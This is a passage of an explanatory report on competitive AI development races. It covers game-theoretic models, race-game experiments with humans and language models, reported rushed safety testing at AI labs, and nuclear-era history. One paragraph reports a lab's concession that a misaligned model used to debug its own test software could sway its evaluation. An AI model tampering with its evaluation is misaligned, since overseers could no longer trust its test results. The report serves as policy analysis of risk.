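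*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In the paper's model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives.

They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from reaching its goal only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of success is negative, yet firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up development, but the risk of disaster when the goal is reached falls if the number of firms is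 below the critical level and rises if it is above. Limiting computing power could therefore increase that risk in an industry with few competitors.

Devoting more computing power to safety may also help less than slowing down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative model of three racing companies, which starts with 5 per cent of computing power going to safety and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Requiring every company to devote 25 per cent to safety lowers that chance to about 54 per cent. A common limit on the share of computing power used for capability research, set at the level best for the companies as a group, lowers it to about 4 per cent.

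### The price of computing power

Governments influence how much computing power developers can afford, through subsidies and export controls. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied how this affects safety. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance, *p*, and safety, *s*, which here means the odds of avoiding a disaster:

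*p* = *B* × (computing power for performance)^*β*

*s* = *A* × (computing power for safety)^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

*A* and *B* measure productivity, *α* and *β* measure how quickly each kind of spending produces results, and *θ* measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If a developer multiplies all its computing power by some factor and keeps the same split, its safety is multiplied by that factor raised to the power *α* − *θβ*.

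For example, if *α* and *β* are both 0.5, doubling computing power lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by about 16 per cent when *θ* is 1.5, but raises them by about 19 per cent when *θ* is 0.5. Making computing power more expensive for everyone therefore improves safety only when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, that is, when danger grows faster than the ability to control it. Nobody knows the value of *θ* for future frontier models.

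Jensen and colleagues also asked which developer a government should subsidise. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes the risk as small as one likes, because its rivals can't compete and it can afford to be careful. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk, even if it goes to the more careful developer. Unless that developer is much more careful than its rival, the rival may cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to offset the added risk. These results come from numerical solutions at many parameter values, not from proofs.

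### Experiments with a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested people's behaviour in a simple online race. About 340 participants played in pairs, each running a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. The choices also earned points:

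| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. The company that had gone further won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize. A winner or tied company then risked losing all its points in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair's group.

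A simple calculation shows what these rules reward. If each player makes the same choice throughout, the expected totals are:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 per cent, Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At the two higher levels, these two fixed plans form a stag hunt, so matching the rival's plan gives the higher payoff.

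Participants chose Unsafe in 56 per cent of the first five rounds, and often did so even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected less unsafe play at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

The rival's last move best predicted whether a player chose Safe or Unsafe. In the fullest analysis, when a player was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe as if the rival had played Safe. Responding this way makes sense given the payoffs at the higher risk levels.

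The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again when they were ahead. These analyses were also exploratory. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment could not measure how much competition itself changed behaviour.

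In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. The share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds varied widely:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is roughly the best strategy given the payoffs. Other models followed quite different rules. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time in races with three, four and five players, so its unsafe rate did not rise steadily with the number of rivals. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so even this comparison is hard to interpret.

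Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk, rather than avoided it, also raised its unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points. When Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model's understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent. A model's play in this game is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave if it helped to run a real developer.

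### Rushed work in structural biology

The best field evidence comes from *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), a study of biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They compete to publish first, and a public database records objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential by using what was known about the protein beforehand to predict how many citations the work would attract.

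Research projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 60 per cent more likely to be in a race with another team than projects at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished the high-potential projects more than two months faster, and the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Controlling for proteins' size and complexity, in case important proteins are harder to work on, reduced the quality effect by only about 10 per cent. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded structural-genomics groups, whose task is to cover many proteins and who publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. Quality fell as potential rose in both groups, but about two and a half times as steeply in the ordinary laboratories, so competition probably accounts for roughly three fifths of the decline there. In a survey experiment, researchers who believed that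 a project was very competitive also said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

Later teams repaired most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. The comparison with AI is closest for faults that a developer can fix after release. The same haste would do far more harm if it caused a failure that nobody could undo.

### Safety resources and testing time at AI companies

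In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received that much and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

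OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the main safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally.

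In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software that tested it. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own evaluation.

These cases show that companies sometimes put a deadline or a product ahead of safety work. Competition's role is less certain, because several accounts rely on unnamed employees and a company with no rivals might also break a promise or rush a launch. Automation can shorten testing without making it worse, but people still need time to discover unexpected capabilities. A proper comparison would need consistent figures for safety spending over time, which companies do not publish.

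### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also make companies more careful. Jensen and colleagues allow for this with a negative *θ*, which means better performance and better safety go together. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were fast but unsafe. Businesses have a similar reason to prefer a reliable AI agent when they let one handle their accounts.

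This incentive varies with the customer. CNAS (2026), a think tank, expects businesses and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often can't judge a product's risks and don't bear all of them. Competition can also raise one firm's safety spending while ending another's. According to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), if a firm can drive a competitor out of the market by investing enough in safety, it may invest exactly that much, and the competitor that leaves stops investing altogether.

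Staff can also reward safety by choosing where they work. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and Amodei's "race to the top" depends partly on such moves. But employees can only reward practices they know about, and high pay or the chance to work on the strongest models may attract them more.

Courts can make carelessness expensive by holding companies liable for harm. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company announced parental controls about a week later. Liability works less well for the disasters in the formal models, because a company cannot pay for damage far greater than its assets, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to order payment.

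Customers and courts mostly respond to harms they can see and trace to a product. They have much less influence over a model that a developer uses only internally, for example to speed up its research. CNAS warns that internal use can hide the risks of misuse and misalignment from governments too.

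## When a disaster would hit every competitor: models of racing and restraint

A disaster large enough to wipe out the AI industry would ruin careful developers along with the one that caused it. Each developer therefore has a selfish reason to want the whole industry to slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

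Economists and philosophers have recently modelled when this shared interest is strong enough to restrain a race. In one model, the size of the disaster does not affect the race, while in another, a bad enough disaster makes each side hold back even if the other does not.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability, *A*, is the sum of its past progress, so racing for two units of time adds two units of capability.

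The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A firm that races advances faster than the threshold, while a firm that moves at speed *g* keeps pace with it.

There is no danger until the more capable firm passes the threshold. After that, a disaster can happen at any time. The hazard rate, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, may rise as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Only the leader's capability affects the danger, so a second firm just behind adds none. If the leader pauses above the threshold, the danger remains until safety catches up.

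Until a disaster, firm *i* earns profits at the rate

e^(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ)

When a firm races, its own progress makes its profits grow at rate *α*, and a racing rival makes them shrink at rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more if they advance together. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*. If profits grow at a constant rate and the hazard is constant, the firm's prospects are worth

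1 / (*r* − growth + hazard)

times its present rate of profit.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = ½. The hazard in it grows during the race, so they summarise it by an effective hazard of 0.9, the constant rate that would make a race starting from the threshold worth the same. The two joint outcomes are then worth:

- **Pacing together:** profits grow at (2 − 1) × ½ = 0.5 and there is no hazard, so the value is 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40.
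- **Racing together:** profits grow at 2 − 1 = 1 and the hazard is 0.9, so the value is 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345.

Both firms would be about 16 per cent better off pacing. Whether they do so depends on where the hazard lies relative to two cutoffs, which are the main result of the paper (Theorem 1):

| Effective hazard | In the example | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
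| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing both firms racing with both pacing. If both switch from pacing to racing, each speeds up by 1 − *g*, so their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Racing together is better when this gain exceeds the hazard.

The upper cutoff is the hazard above which a leader would slow down even if its rival always races. The leader gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of growth and gets nothing in return from the rival, so the hazard must be higher before slowing is worthwhile. At 0.9, both firms prefer joint pacing, but neither would slow down if it expected the other to race regardless.

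To see why, suppose the leader is exactly on the threshold and 0.1 ahead. If it paces, the rival closes the gap at speed ½ and catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's profits stay constant, because its own progress adds 2 × ½ and the rival's subtracts 1 × 1. This safe interval is worth (1 − e^(−0.6))/3 = 0.150. Both firms then race from a tie, which adds e^(−0.6) × 0.345 = 0.189. The total is 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing at once. A firm tied with its rival has even less reason to slow down alone, because the rival would still push the frontier forward just as fast.

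Pacing can be stable at this hazard only because each firm responds to the other. In one version, the follower races until it catches up, the leader waits for it, and both then keep to the threshold. The leader has to give up its lead, which would be hard for a company that thinks its lead gives it influence over how others build AI. In another version, the firms start level and both pace themselves, but if either stops doing so, they race permanently.

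Faster safety research generally helps. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, so pacing would be the only stable outcome at a constant hazard of 0.9. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises gently enough above the threshold, racing remains stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Racing firms then stay close to the threshold, so they run little risk.

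Restraint is also easier before the firms pass the threshold. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two tied firms would rather keep racing than pause if safety needs more than about 0.12 units of time to catch up, because during a pause they face the same risk while their profits stop growing.

### How hidden progress undermines restraint

In the model so far, each firm sees what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh extend it by assuming that a new AI system stays inside the company for a time *L* before it becomes visible, earns profits and creates risk.

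Suppose both firms are pacing and one secretly begins to race. The other keeps pacing for *L* units of time, discovers the deception and races from then on. Take the same numbers, with a constant hazard of 0.9:

- Before discovery, the cheat's profits grow at 2 × 1 − 1 × ½ = 1.5, so the denominator in the formula for value is 3 − 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4.
- After discovery, they grow at 2 − 1 = 1, so it is 3 − 1 + 0.9 = 2.9.

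Cheating is therefore worth

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9

If the rival finds out at once, *B*(*L*) is 0.345, less than the 0.40 from honest pacing. If the rival never finds out, it is 0.417, which is more. Setting *B*(*L*) equal to 0.40 gives e^(−2.4*L*) = 0.232, so *L* ≈ 0.61. Pacing therefore lasts only if each firm's work becomes visible within about 0.61 units of time. With a longer lag, a firm that cheats builds a large enough lead to make the later race worthwhile.

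The limit is very sensitive to the hazard, falling to about 0.09 when the hazard is 0.6 instead of 0.9. Pacing fails however short the lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

The time units are arbitrary, so 0.61 has no fixed length in months. If a company discounted profits at 30 per cent a year, one unit would be ten years and the limit would be about six years. The example shows that secrecy makes restraint harder, but it does not show how many weeks a developer can safely keep a model private.

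Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR track their internal progress. This could matter more than their model implies, because the model counts only the risk from deployed AI systems. A system that a company uses internally could cause a disaster before any rival knew it existed.

In *Racing to Ruin*, their earlier model, stopping is permanent and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees the other stop immediately, the race ends no later than when further progress adds proportionally less to profits than to the risk of disaster. If firms are slow to see each other stop, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

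The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other to stop. If each thinks its rival is likely enough never to stop, both race until disaster. When trust is moderate, faster detection can do harm, because a firm may then prefer to let its rival stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that detection has to become even faster before immediate stopping is stable again.

### A prize for arriving first

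Gan's November 2026 model follows three racing companies from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research, gives 5 per cent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

Computing power doubles every six months, and four times as much of it makes research twice as fast. If a company devotes *x* per cent to capability research, the period lasts

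12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/*x*)) months

With a share of 50 per cent, this gives 18 months. Cutting the share to 25 per cent adds only about four months, because the company reaches each later stage with more computing power.

In Gan's analysis, danger comes both from using a model of a given capability and from training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both dangers, and a year of it cuts the later hazard by almost two thirds. A month's delay lets researchers learn more before each stage, but the industry also spends longer with dangerous models. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from this delay the value of a month.

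A company accepts another month's delay if this value exceeds a hurdle, which has three parts when companies race:

- **Discounting (0.25 per cent a month).** Later profits are worth less.
- **Hazard that the company ignores (0.50 per cent).** Its slowdown also protects the other two companies, but it does not count that benefit.
- **The contest (7.5 per cent).** Half of the industry's final value is a prize for commercial leadership, and arriving early improves a company's odds of winning it. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

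The total is about 8.3 per cent a month. A rule that binds all three companies faces only the first part, 0.25 per cent, because it accounts for everyone's safety and one of them wins the prize anyway. The rule that is best for the companies jointly is therefore far slower than the race:

| Case | Research share | Length | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
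| They race, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

If every company also had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, the best common rule would lower the risk to 4.1 per cent.

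A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a complete halt, and it would have to last almost six years. The model also has no foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so the row with at most 12 months' delay is a better guide to what American companies could do by themselves. In that row, the risk falls from 75 to 47 per cent.

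Removing the contest eliminates 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if companies still don't take full account of the hazard they create, but only 39 per cent if they all do so first. The contest and the ignored hazard reinforce each other, so neither percentage measures the importance of the contest by itself.

### One company's restraint, open publication and the White House Accord

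If only one of the three companies adopts the 0.06 per cent share, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This fall is 27 per cent of the improvement that a common rule would bring.

Most of that reduction comes from the restrained company itself. Each company accounts for a third of the industry's hazard, and this one removes nearly all of its third. Even if its rivals did not react, the risk would fall to about 61 per cent. In the model with the safety threshold, by contrast, a company level with its rival achieves nothing by slowing down alone, because only the most advanced AI model creates danger.

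Whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize. With a smaller prize than Gan assumes, a small slowdown by one company makes the others speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about unilateral restraint. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that in their model, a company that credibly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too.

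If every company immediately published all its capability findings, the companies would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone enforcing it. No company could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each company's research would also move the whole industry forward, so each would weigh the full hazard against its own gain.

Gan points out that real publication falls short of this ideal. Companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning for a narrower proposal, which would require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research, perhaps 5 per cent at first and 25 per cent later, and publish the results. Because it would have to publish the results, a company that used that computing power for capability research would pay the full cost but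 share the benefit with its competitors. The project is more hesitant about the United States publishing all its AI research unilaterally than under an international deal.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up as before.

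Safety measures can still lower the risk, but companies offset part of the benefit by racing faster. If the audits led every company to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, the research share would rise from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving less computing power for customers. If the audits instead made safety research 25 per cent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if companies kept the same speed. But companies would raise their research share to 61 per cent, so the risk would fall only to 66 per cent.

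The model's conclusion about speed follows almost directly from its assumption that the Accord changes safety work but does not restrict research shares. The model does not cover what companies might learn about each other through audits and regular meetings. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such knowledge could make restraint stable if it included unreleased AI models. However, the Accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals may learn little.

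### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions in Gan's model, taken from a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap the risk that each company may create. The project was "highly uncertain" about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment, and gave concrete numbers only as an example. In that example, three companies take 18 months at full speed and run a 75 per cent risk of irreversible AI takeover. The cap reduces the risk to about 40 per cent.

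Gan uses that 40 per cent differently, as the risk remaining after a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power frozen. This determines how much a month of safety research is worth in the model. Gan also assumes the 50 per cent research share, and sets the strength of the contest so that this share is each racing company's best choice. The model produces the 69 months and the 6 per cent, but both results depend on all these choices. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper on restraint between countries, takes its inputs from the same scenario and adds a follower six months behind.

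With a full-speed risk of 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent. The rule is still worthwhile, but it prevents 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. In some other cases the calibration fails, because no strength of contest makes a 50 per cent research share the companies' best choice. This happens if:

- the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months;
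- the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent;
- the risk after the 12-month pause is above about 49 per cent;
- more than about 79 per cent of the hazard comes from using models, as opposed to training stronger ones.

Plausible estimates fall within the first two cases. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch of progress range from 9 to 18 months. Median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, although Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

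Companies still race even if the calibration is wrong. If competition stays as strong and the full-speed period lasts nine months, they race as hard as they can, and the risk of disaster is 77 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent under a common rule. Whether safety research achieves anything matters more than the calibration. If it achieves nothing, delay only prolongs the danger, and even a common rule would not slow development.

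### When the size of the disaster cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the bleakest conclusion. The paper, first posted in December 2025, models two players who are each ready to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human cognitive work). The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower.

Let *V* be the value of the technology, *I* the cost of deploying it, *π* the probability that it is safe and *D* the cost of a disaster to each player. The follower gets a share *S* of the value. The payoffs are:

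Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both. When a player compares leading with following, it cancels out, and leading is better whenever

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

The leader expects to gain from deployment, however, only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*)

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players hurry to deploy a technology that they expect to leave them worse off. For example, suppose *I* = 1, *D* = 10 and *π* = 0.5, and the follower gets nothing. The players race once *V* exceeds 2, but deployment is worthwhile only when *V* exceeds 12. Doubling *D* raises the second threshold to 22 and leaves the first at 2, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring anyone from racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that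 firms may race for a prize with negative expected value, but in their model this happens only when there are enough firms.

A player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's is even keener to go first. Suppose it gives itself a 50 per cent chance of success and its rival 40 per cent. With *D* = 10, pre-empting the rival avoids an expected loss of 1, which equals the cost of deployment. The player would therefore deploy first even if the technology had no economic value. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It rises with *D*, so a frightening accident could speed up the race if each player trusts only itself.

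Tan proposes to change the payoffs by making the leader liable for unsafe deployment or by guaranteeing the follower a share of the gains. In the example, either an extra loss of 20 (twice *D*) for the leader or about 45 per cent of the value for the follower would delay deployment until it benefited the two players jointly. Tan acknowledges that no company could post collateral for twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller sums would still delay deployment somewhat.

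The cancellation depends on comparing leading only with following. If *V* is 6 in the example, leading is worth −3 and following −5, but each player gets 0 if both wait. A player should therefore deploy first if it expects the other to deploy, and otherwise wait. This is a stag hunt, in which evidence that the rival is holding back can stop the race. Tan rules this out by assuming that a race is already under way and that each player takes the other's acceleration for granted.

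### When states prefer to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely. In the paper's May 2026 model, two states each choose once whether to pause or race. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced, and no chance if it paused.

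A safe win is worth 1, and in the harshest version a safe loss is worth 0. A catastrophe does harm *C* to each state, and *C* can be much larger than 1. If two equal states both race or both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. When luck plays a small part, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82 per cent of the time.

If the other state pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Pausing is better when *C* is above about 1.6. If the other state races, *C* must exceed about 8.9 before pausing is better. There are again three ranges:

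| Cost of catastrophe, relative to a safe win | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

These cutoffs fall quickly when luck matters more. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances less. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers them.

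However, a front-runner with a lead large enough to win 95 per cent of even contests pauses whatever the other state does. The laggard still races unless *C* is above about 3.9, because racing while the front-runner pauses raises its chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent.

In this model, even if both states pause, one of them still wins the race and gets a perfectly safe superintelligence. "Pausing" here is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium, which would keep both states from getting superintelligence for as long as it lasted.

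Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see *C* as higher. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes, which show that more people take the danger seriously. These are much weaker evidence of how governments would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival, which is what *C* measures.

### The assumptions behind the different answers

The models disagree mainly about what a developer achieves by holding back alone and whether its rival can respond:

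| Model | Effect of holding back alone | Rival's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Avoids danger only while the developer is ahead | Can slow down or retaliate once it sees what happened | Racing or pacing, depending on the hazard |
| Gan | Removes most of the developer's own third of the hazard | Chooses one fixed research share | Racing, unless a rule binds everyone |
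| Tan | None, because the rival deploys with the same risk | None, because the first deployment decides the race | Racing, however bad the disaster |
| Roussel and colleagues | Makes the developer's own win safe | None, because both choose once | Racing or pausing, depending on the cost of disaster |

Voluntary restraint can last in the first model but not in the second because only the first allows retaliation. Gan finds that a pledge to keep to the common rule would collapse, because each company would gain by speeding up again. But companies in that model choose their research shares only once, so rivals cannot respond to a broken pledge by racing faster. Gan acknowledges that the results could differ if companies could change their strategies over time.

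Frontier developers watch each other's releases and adjust their plans, which favours a model in which they can respond to each other. They see much less of each other's internal work, so a response may come late. A model in which each developer makes a single, final choice is more realistic if one deployment would settle the race. Leads among American companies have lasted weeks or months, which suggests that no release has yet come close to settling it. That could change if a developer automated its research and gained a much larger lead.

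The value of the prize matters in every model. In Tan's model, players stop racing to be first if the follower gets half the gains, and in Gan's, removing the contest lengthens development from 18 to 55 months. Because developers act on what they expect, believing that the winner takes everything makes restraint harder even if the belief is false.

All four models assume, without explaining, how much safer AI would become during a slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at a fixed speed, and Gan infers its progress from another group's illustrative guess. Tan assumes that the chance of success rises with research time, while Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses can make superintelligence completely safe. If safety research needs experiments on more capable AI systems, a slowdown would also hold back some of that research, and all four models would overstate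 the benefits of slowing down.

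## Historical comparisons: the atomic bomb, the nuclear test moratorium and recombinant DNA

In most of these models, each competitor knows how close its rivals are, or at least the odds. Governments in the 1940s and 1950s had to guess, and their declassified records show that they often guessed wrong. Competitors also sometimes stopped, as when the nuclear powers suspended testing for nearly three years without a treaty, and when biologists halted some gene-splicing experiments for seven months while they worked out safety rules.

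### The race against Germany

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and published the result almost at once. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw that fission might make an atomic bomb possible and urged his colleagues to keep further findings secret. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), describes a meeting in New York in March 1939 at which Szilard, Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi discussed whether to publish their work on chain reactions. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted the majority's decision not to. Szilard's attempt at secrecy failed because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris would not join. In April the team published evidence that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and their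 war office started a nuclear project.

Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939, but the American programme spent only about $15 million in its first three years. It spent about $1.8 billion in the next three.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) writes in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as the American programme moved from research to production. On 22 June Arthur Compton, who led the bomb research in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German project, but he assumed that German physicists were as good as American ones and might have started earlier. He also wanted his own project to go faster, and the warning helped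 him argue for that.

Compton was right about what German physicists knew, which was much the same as what American physicists knew, but he was wrong about what the German government would do. At about the same time, the Germans decided not to give the bomb priority because they thought that it would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German bomb project was making no real progress. The British had a spy at a German scientific publisher, could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of the huge factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely. But he told the British that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final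 conclusion" while any real doubt remained. Intelligence could not rule out a hidden project, so only Germany's defeat could meet his standard.

Other officials changed their minds sooner. In February 1944 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he described the race in the past tense. That November, an Allied scientific intelligence mission found German research papers in Strasbourg. In a statement quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called the papers "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons. At the time he was less sure and wanted further investigation, which settled the question in spring 1945.

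When the Americans captured Heisenberg, the Germans were still just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction in a reactor, according to the CIA scientist Henry Lowenhaupt in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*. The Americans had achieved one in December 1942, so on that measure Germany was more than two years behind. Steury (2005) says in passing, in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb by then, but this is almost certainly wrong.

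### Why the Manhattan Project continued

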